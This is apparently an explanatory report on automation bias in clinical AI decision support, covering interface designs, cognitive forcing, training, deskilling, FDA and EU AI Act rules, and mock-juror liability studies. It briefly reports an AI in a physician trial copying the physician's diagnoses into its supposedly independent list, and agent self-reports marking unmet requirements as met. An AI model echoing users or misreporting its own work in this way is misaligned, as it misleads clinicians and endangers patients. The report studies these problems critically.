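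The researchers then built a new interface around the list. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve people each judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one, and half the answers were wrong.

People who correctly identified an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, but the published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The difference in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the old interface. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. These averages cover only 11 decisions each, so the size of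 the increase is very uncertain.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the green ticks may have contributed. The ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface still displayed a tick. A clinician could easily take that tick as confirmation that the requirement had been met. The evidence card avoided this problem because it showed people where to look without indicating what they would find.

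### Making people think first

Making checking easier won't help if clinicians never consider checking. Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt quick acceptance. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to slow people down.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but misidentified the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice at once. The others had one of three cognitive forcing designs:

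- They had to click a button to see the advice.
- They had to give their own answer first, and could then change it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

The table shows how often people picked out the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
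| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but people who had no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Forcing left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Since it helped when the advice was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the advice was right, from about 72% to 67% judging by the figures. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

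Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted their design less did better when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off between how well a design works and how acceptable it is. The lower trust may partly be a result of noticing the AI's mistakes. Still, it would be unwise to choose among the 14 clinical displays by popularity alone.

Cognitive forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among those high in need for cognition. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to replace,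 so the evidence for a gap is mixed.

Results from medical tasks are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric judgments of violence risk, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A 30-second wait is tolerable in a 15-minute experiment, but repeating it for 60 recommendations would take half an hour of a doctor's shift.

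### Who should answer first?

The most natural form of cognitive forcing in medicine is asking doctors for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order matters, using 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own, while others answered first. In both groups, the AI then compared the two analyses, pointed out disagreements and criticised each diagnosis.

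Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant. But physicians who answered first scored 8.9 points lower (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient. After the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions, physicians who answered first also took longer, averaging 723 seconds per case instead of 631.

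The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 87%, so any workflow that led physicians to follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. This result therefore doesn't show that physicians who answer first are worse at catching errors. Among those physicians, seeing the AI's analysis improved the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. A trial with planted errors could show whether recording their own answer first helps physicians resist bad advice.

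The trial revealed a problem with having physicians answer first. The AI received their answers and seems to have copied from them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. Lopez and colleagues found the same false confirmation when they gave models a clinician's reasoning. Software could avoid this by having the AI answer before it receives the doctor's answer, then hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has committed to one.

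Asking doctors for their own answer before showing them the software's helps mainly when their answer is right. If a doctor had wrongly chosen ceftriaxone and the software then recommended it too, the doctor would have less reason to open the culture results. To expose this shared error, the interface would have to prompt the doctor for reasons against the drug.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues that clinicians should keep doing some of the reasoning themselves. It warns that clinicians who hand this work to an AI may also stop judging whether the AI's reasoning is good enough. The paper is a design proposal and doesn't show that software built this way would catch more errors.

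### Writing a consult note to the chatbot

In the second phase of their think-aloud study, Rahdari and colleagues used consult notes as a gentler way to make clinicians think first. Each note contained a summary of the patient and a question for a specialist, so it was a longer and more structured prompt than clinicians usually typed in the first phase.

The clinicians who wrote notes checked whether the model had identified the main problem and whether its answer fit the patient's constraints. One marked which parts of the answer matched those constraints. Another objected that "hemodynamic assessment", an assessment of the patient's circulation, wasn't really a step, and that the answer should have included giving the patient oxygen. A third still read selectively, but described a plan to start with the top three recommendations and then go to the section on managing the circulation.

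Writing a note may help because it makes clinicians spell out what a good answer has to take into account. They can then compare the AI's answer with the note as well as with the plan in their heads. Clinicians already write such notes when they consult a specialist, so the extra work would feel familiar.

But the researchers did not assign clinicians to the phases at random. Different people took part in each phase, and those in the second received more step-by-step guidance, which could have made them more attentive by itself. The researchers also don't report separate rates of selective scanning for the two phases. The study included only five clinicians and no planted errors, so its result is promising but still needs to be tested in a trial.

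A note can also pass on the clinician's mistakes. If the doctor wrongly writes "no history of resistant bacteria", the model's answer will probably rely on it and still meet every constraint in the note when the doctor checks. A template with a blank for "previous cultures, including other clinics" would be more useful, because the doctor would have to look up the results to fill it in.

### Why clinicians reject percentages

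Clinicians can't check everything, so it would help them to know which advice is most doubtful. Participants in the study by Rahdari and colleagues disliked being shown this as a percentage. One said a 63% confidence figure "doesn't map to any decision I actually make". Another called the numbers "fake-precise", and a third compared the display to a statistics paper.

They had a point about precision, because the researchers had prompted the model to express its recommendations as percentages, and a model can produce a percentage that doesn't match how often it is right. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive that models gave unfamiliar kinds of patients the same confidence scores as textbook cases (*Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, 2026).

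Even when a confidence percentage is accurate, the clinician still has to decide whether to check the recommendation. If a recommendation has a 63% chance of being right, 37 in 100 like it are wrong. That risk easily justifies spending three minutes on the culture results when choosing a septic patient's antibiotic, but it might not justify three minutes of checking for a mild antacid. Software could make this judgment itself and display "check cultures before prescribing" when the risk is high enough. Clinicians evidently don't object to all numbers, since their favourite design was full of numerical scores. Those scores helped them choose between drugs, while the confidence figure didn't suggest any action.

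Percentages also did little for the lay people in the meal experiment. One of the designs that showed advice immediately also stated the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. People who saw it did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

### Questions and traffic lights

A system can also express doubt by asking for missing information. *Beyond overconfidence* sets out BODHI (bridging, open, discerning, humble and inquiring), a design framework under which a system should separate confident predictions from uncertain ones and seek more information when a diagnosis is unclear. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the framework increased how often two models asked an appropriate clarifying question, from less than 8% to 97% for one and from zero to about 74% for the other.

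A question such as "Has she had urine cultures at another clinic?" would be far more useful to the emergency doctor than "63% confident", because the doctor would know what evidence to look for. But these results only show what models do with written cases, not how clinicians respond. A busy doctor may skip a question as readily as a paragraph, especially if every answer comes with a question.

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, propose a way to estimate doubt more accurately. Their system, GLEAN, follows an AI's diagnosis step by step and updates the chance that it is right:

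log-odds after a step = log-odds before it + evidence from the step

The odds are the chance that the diagnosis is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Suppose the two chances are equal, and a scan then shows something four times as likely if the diagnosis is right as if it is wrong. The odds become four to one, which means an 80% chance that the diagnosis is right. Nobody can calculate the strength of the evidence from each step exactly, so a language model rates how well the step fits clinical guidelines. A statistical model fitted to cases with known answers then converts the ratings into a probability. If the result is uncertain, GLEAN consults more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with alternative diagnoses.

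In tests on hospital records covering three diseases, GLEAN ranked a correct diagnosis above an incorrect one about 94% of the time. These rankings could help a hospital decide which cases to send for closer review. But GLEAN would probably approve ceftriaxone, because the drug fits the guidelines when the patient's record shows no resistant bacteria.

The best clinical evidence for showing clinicians an AI's uncertainty comes from a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the earlier trial of physicians using ChatGPT with planted errors. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The rating was the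 average of ratings from three language models of different families.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in those cases. So physicians can apparently benefit from a number, at least when it comes with a colour and varies by case. But the trial tested the whole package, so it can't show whether the number, the colour or the general accuracy figure made the difference.

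The higher score also doesn't prove that physicians checked more, since some may have seen a red light and ignored ChatGPT. The lights may work better on planted errors than on real ones, because other models can probably detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted into a good answer but may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

In the ceftriaxone case, three models given the same incomplete record would probably all miss the old culture and turn the light green, giving the doctor even less reason to look. It would be safer for the software to show what it had searched, for example "cultures from this hospital only". The doctor would then know that the other clinic's results still need checking, and the software wouldn't have to estimate its own accuracy. Participants in the agent study similarly valued the list of assumptions and asked for more information about what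 the agent had failed to find.

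## Does training keep clinicians' judgement engaged?

Training can teach clinicians how AI fails, let them practise catching its errors, or preserve the skill they need to judge a case without it. There is little evidence so far that general courses on AI make clinicians better at rejecting wrong advice. Practice with a failing system helps, but perhaps only against the kind of failure people practised on. Whether using AI erodes clinical skill is still disputed.

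### What AI-literacy courses achieve

The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. A hospital might well offer its staff similar training. In this trial, the physicians' scores still fell when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

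But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14, or the same 14. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes an earlier trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan that also had no untrained group. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice.

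Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, ran a training experiment with 36 Estonian school students. One group spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The other read only a short introduction. Everyone then worked through eight maths puzzles, and half of the ChatGPT recommendations they received were wrong.

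Students who had read the longer text followed 49% of the wrong recommendations and 63% of the right ones. The other students followed 56% of the wrong ones and 81% of the right ones. Only the difference for right recommendations was statistically significant. By these figures, students who had read the longer text were right about whether to use ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Half of the advice was wrong, so more scepticism should have helped, but the students who had read the longer text mostly became more sceptical of the correct advice.

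They also felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, so a hospital that evaluated a course by asking staff what they had learned could easily think it had worked. Students who rejected a wrong answer often didn't find the right one. Across both groups, they solved the puzzle in only 22 of the 69 cases where they rejected a wrong recommendation.

A four-minute text is a weak test of AI education. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance, one of which used a text warning specifically that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. They also cite a study in which clinicians "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely as those "extremely familiar" with it to choose the treatment the AI recommended. However, clinicians who know about machine learning may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

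General warnings look less promising. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments in which people classified images with AI advice that got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it. This fits the school experiment, since a general warning gives people no way to tell which advice is wrong.

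Longer, more practical teaching may do better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils dealt with a chatbot during a science task, at least in the short term. It argues that courses should teach people both how AI works and how to manage their own use of it.

### Teaching specific failures

A course could instead teach clinicians which cases a particular system tends to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a pattern of errors is worth teaching:

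coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit it

The hypothetical antibiotic system is right for 95% of patients with a first infection and 65% of those who have carried resistant bacteria. Among 100 patients of each kind, it makes five errors in the first group and 35 in the second. The pattern "has carried resistant bacteria" therefore has a coverage of 35/40, or 88%, and an error ratio of 35/65, or 0.54. Doctors who learned this one pattern would know where most of the errors were.

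Clinicians would also have to recognise the patients a pattern applies to. The septic woman's record wrongly showed no resistant bacteria, so her doctor would not have put her in the risky group. "Has had treatment at another clinic" might be a more useful pattern to teach, even if its error ratio were lower, because the doctor can ask the patient about it.

Stringham and colleagues tested this kind of teaching on 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants decided whether they would use a language model for each of 20 exam questions. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen participants became better at predicting when the model would fail.

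The lesson also misled participants about some topics. Their accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions of the model's weaknesses to questions the descriptions didn't fit. The experiment had no untrained group, so seeing the questions twice may also have helped.

An earlier study found that the same teaching method didn't make people's answers more accurate when they worked with a language model. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may correctly expect the AI to be wrong and still not know the right answer. Unlike participants in an exam experiment, a doctor in that position can ask a colleague or order a test.

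Hospitals would also have to update the lesson. In a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5 but only one for GPT-4o. If a supplier replaced the model behind the antibiotic system, doctors might keep checking for errors the system no longer made and miss new ones.

### Practising with a system that fails

The best evidence on practice comes from industrial automation. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings, such as tank levels and gas flows.

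The researchers warned all participants that the aid could fail. During practice, it missed two of the ten faults for half of them and worked perfectly for the rest. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it began to make mistakes.

| What happened in the test | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
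| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice helped much more than a warning did at the first missed alarm. By the second missed alarm, the group without practice had almost caught up, probably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. Hospital doctors could learn it in a practice session, without a patient coming to harm.

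But practice with missed alarms did not protect participants from the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who had encountered wrong diagnoses during practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. For the antibiotic system, this suggests that doctors should practise both with wrong recommendations and with cases where the software fails to warn them about an ineffective drug.

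In the same experiment, while the aid was still reliable, participants who later caught its wrong diagnosis looked at 89% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis. But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong and still missed the conflict, so a course that only taught people to open the right screens wouldn't have helped them. These percentages are rough because the analysis included just 23 participants, all of them new to the task.

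A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But training can be worthwhile without preventing every error, and cutting missed faults from 80% to 18% would be a large benefit in most hospitals.

Practice can also make people too distrustful. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people produced diagrams using AI with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the AI less. A training session in which half the advice was wrong could therefore lead doctors to reject good advice from a system that is right 95% of the time. Trainers could reduce this risk by including plenty of correct advice and telling doctors how often the real system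 fails.

There is much less clinical evidence on practice. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, followed by a case in which they ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy didn't change, so they seem to have noticed its influence without knowing whether it was good or bad.

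Hayden and colleagues recommend following such exercises with a teacher-led discussion. This seems sensible, because a student the AI has just misled may otherwise leave thinking it helped. However, all the students had the lecture, and the study didn't compare students with and without such a discussion. It is hard to find trials that show clinicians how often they accepted wrong advice and then test them on new errors.

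Clinicians may also need practice in acting on what they notice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation study, residents read breast images alongside AI risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where they had categorised the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Residents who received feedback only on the category would not learn that they had made this mistake.

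### Does using AI erode skill?

Clinicians who lose the ability to judge a case themselves have less to check the AI against. The most direct evidence that they might lose it comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Endoscopists often measure their performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

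Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez summarises, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using such software routinely. The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Lower detection remained associated with the software's introduction after adjustment for other factors.

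The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, so the drop could have another cause. Sánchez mentions changes over time, seasonal variation and differences between patients. If endoscopists had tended to use the AI for patients they thought likely to have adenomas, for example, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

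*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) addressed the last question with 13 Norwegian endoscopists and 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
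|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced group improved, but almost all of the improvement disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists. The three members with the lowest detection rates at the start did 299 of the group's 678 examinations before AI was introduced, but only 56 of 476 after it was removed.

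Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unassisted work while the endoscopists were still using AI for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after AI was no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Endoscopists who expect the software to point things out may search less actively, then return to their old habits without it. If so, the loss would matter most in hospitals that use AI for only some patients.

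The Norwegian trial is also consistent with some lasting harm. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%. Since AI hadn't improved their detection, they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill.

Even if the Polish result is right, using the software could still increase the number of adenomas found overall. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If detection rose that much in examinations with AI and fell by six points in those without it, a hospital would find more adenomas overall once it used AI in more than roughly 30–40% of examinations. But studies of routine practice have found smaller benefits or none, and patients examined without AI would still be worse off.

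AI might help trainees build skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists trained with AI did better in later independent colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so the result may reflect differences between the individuals rather than their training. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* (2025) warns that trainees who get used to AI may struggle when it isn't available.

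AI that comments on a clinician's own decisions may teach more than AI that makes the first suggestion. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes as they work. Among clinicians with the tool, the rate of initial mistakes fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it stayed at 45–50% among those without it. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. But some may have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts, and the study doesn't show how they would do without the tool. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end of the study, possibly because they had stopped paying attention.

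None of these studies tests whether reading a language model's reasoning weakens a doctor's own. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026) shows that warnings about this come mostly from viewpoint articles and surveys, though it also cites some experimental evidence that convenience can reduce independent thinking.

### Reasoning first and consulting the AI second

One proposal is to have clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's. This might help beginners most, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong AI advice. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), recommends an independent first assessment, structured checks for contradictions, simulations with deliberately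 wrong AI advice, and a pause when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. The pause depends on the doctor noticing the conflict.

Doctors who reason first may benefit less from AI advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first also scored lower on final diagnosis and next steps. Committing to a plan may protect doctors from bad advice by making them less open to advice in general. Educators would therefore need to teach doctors to test their own plan as well as the AI's.

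The following exercise is an illustration of how a hospital might do this, and nobody has tested it as a programme. For the septic patient, the doctor would:

1. Commit to a plan. The doctor writes down "ceftriaxone" before seeing the software's recommendation.
2. Name a finding that would refute it. The doctor writes "an earlier urine culture with bacteria resistant to ceftriaxone".
3. Look for that finding in the chart. The doctor opens the culture results from all clinics and finds the one from two months ago.
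4. Read the AI's reasons. The doctor now knows that the statement about resistant bacteria is false.

The second and third steps matter most, because they make the doctor look for evidence against the plan before seeing whether the AI's output supports it. A doctor who reads the AI's explanation last already has facts to compare it with, and may still find something in it they hadn't considered.

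A trainer could run the exercise with 12 cases. The software's advice might be right in eight, wrong in two, and missing in two where it should have warned the doctor. In some of the eight, the doctor's own first plan should be wrong, so that doctors also practise changing their minds. Afterwards, each doctor would see how much right and wrong advice they had followed, and whether they had opened the decisive result. Because each doctor would face only four software errors, these figures could start a discussion but would not reliably measure the doctor's skill.

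The exercise depends on clinical knowledge, because a doctor who doesn't think of resistance won't name it as the finding that would change the plan. Sánchez cites research finding that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at reducing bias has had inconsistent results. The exercise also takes several minutes per patient, so doctors could realistically use it only for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

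## What do regulators and courts assume about the clinician's check?

US and EU rules mostly concern whether software lets clinicians check its advice, not whether they do. Courts have decided few cases, but mock jurors seem to blame doctors more for missing a diagnosis that an AI caught. That could push doctors to accept an AI's advice regardless of its explanation.

### The FDA's independent-review test

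The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempted some decision support. The agency's current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out the law's four conditions. To be exempt, software must:

1. not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing
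2. work with medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional
4. aim to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first condition excludes software that analyzes scans, so the exemption matters most for tools that use the patient's record, including many that give written reasons.

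The guidance isn't binding, but it describes how developers can meet the fourth condition. They should explain in plain language which data the software uses and how they built and tested it. They should also show the facts about the patient that bear on the recommendation, point out missing data, and put the most relevant information first to avoid overload.

Two of the FDA's invented examples fail only the fourth condition. One program, trained on 100,000 cases, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because doctors can't see which information it takes from the record, which variables influenced the advice, or enough about the training data to judge whether it suits their patients. The other ranks treatments for depression, and fails partly because it doesn't supply the full reports of the studies behind the ranking. In both examples, the FDA assumes that doctors have the time and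 training to assess the studies. It judges the programs by what doctors can see and doesn't consider how often they would look.

The FDA takes automation bias into account for urgent decisions. It reasons that people under time pressure can't adequately consider other information, so software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition. The 2022 guidance put this limit under the third condition, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), and the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical".

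The revision also relaxed the FDA's usual expectation that exempt software offer options instead of a single directive. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. It issued the revision on 6 January 2026 and a small correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA didn't seek public comment on the 6 January version, which is unusual for changes this large. They also quote the commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

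One of the FDA's examples of the relaxed rule is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, which closely resembles the system that recommended ceftriaxone. But the woman in the ceftriaxone example has sepsis, and the FDA treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, partly because the decision is urgent. The antibiotic system's status might therefore depend on whether its maker intends it for urinary infections in general or for septic patients, even though the doctor on the night shift would have equally little time in either case.

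### If clinicians seldom review the basis

Developers don't need FDA clearance to sell exempt software, so the clinician's review is supposed to provide some of the protection the agency otherwise would. Suppose an exempt program gives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and that reviewing the basis for a recommendation reveals half of the errors. The program is exempt however often doctors do this, but 25 errors get through if they do it every time and about 43 if they do it three times in ten.

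A reasonable defence of this approach is that developers don't control how carefully doctors read. The same program might get close attention in one hospital and almost none in another. Regulators don't treat a textbook as a device just because some readers skim it. Requiring clearance wouldn't make doctors read more carefully, though it would give them better evidence of how often the software is right.

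The FDA could ask for evidence about clinicians' behaviour without a new law. It already says in its guidance that developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth condition. Such a test could include planted errors and count how many of them clinicians catch, but the FDA doesn't ask for this in the guidance.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. This applies particularly to systems that make recommendations for a person to decide on, as decision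 support does.

Awareness is a modest goal, because general warnings about AI errors have had little effect in experiments. Like the FDA's test, Article 14 is mainly about what a system's design lets people do. But the Act also requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so it doesn't rely on design alone.

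None of this applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by existing product-safety laws, which include the medical device rules. They will apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to a separate list of sensitive uses that includes the triage of emergency patients.

Even then, many systems may be exempt from Article 14. A provider that has put a particular model of a system on the market by the relevant date can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A private hospital could therefore buy an antibiotic system in 2031 that has never had to meet the article's requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

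The European Commission can also limit Article 14 for medical devices where device law already provides equivalent protection, and must specify those cases by August 2027. A further proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

The 2026 regulation also softened the Act's training requirement. Hospitals must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

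### A US agency doubts the reviewer

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) is more sceptical about the clinician's check than the FDA, which belongs to the same US government department. In a brief on AI in healthcare, AHRQ describes clinicians turning from decision-makers into reviewers of AI output, with each clinician as "the final filter". This role relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which AHRQ calls "an assumption that does not always hold true".

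AHRQ gives several reasons why people over-rely on automation. They watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. A plausible suggestion makes it harder to think of alternatives, and clinicians may scrutinize output less when it agrees with what they already suspect. People also over-rely on automation more when they are busy. The FDA's exclusion of urgent decisions deals only with this last reason, and the others could affect a doctor who has plenty of time.

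According to the brief, hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' workload, but clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit. If the antibiotic system saves a doctor four minutes and checking the cultures takes three, a doctor who checks them saves only one minute.

Letting software write the notes may also weaken the check, because people remember information better when they produce it themselves. A doctor who remembers less about the patient is less likely to notice when advice doesn't fit. AHRQ bases these concerns largely on general research into automation and human thinking, so they give reason to doubt the check but don't show how often it fails.

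### What mock jurors decide

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that few legal precedents show how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. Researchers have therefore tested the question on mock jurors. In the main study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 lay people to judge lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

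The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which didn't mention AI. In the others, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. The table combines figures for the brain bleed from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

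| What participants read about the brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it misses bleeds | about 33% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% |

When the AI had found the lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient.

The AI's correct warning raised the share of participants who sided with the patient who had the bleed by about 17 percentage points. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist lowered it by about six points. If each participant judged only one case, the groups had roughly 130 people each. With groups that small, chance could easily explain the six-point drop, but probably not the 17-point rise.

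Bettelheim reports that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein says this is because people tend to think of AI as "magic" and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This doesn't obviously explain the third row of the table, where the radiologist and the AI agreed. Perhaps participants who knew the error rate was low concluded that a bleed the AI had missed must have been hard to see.

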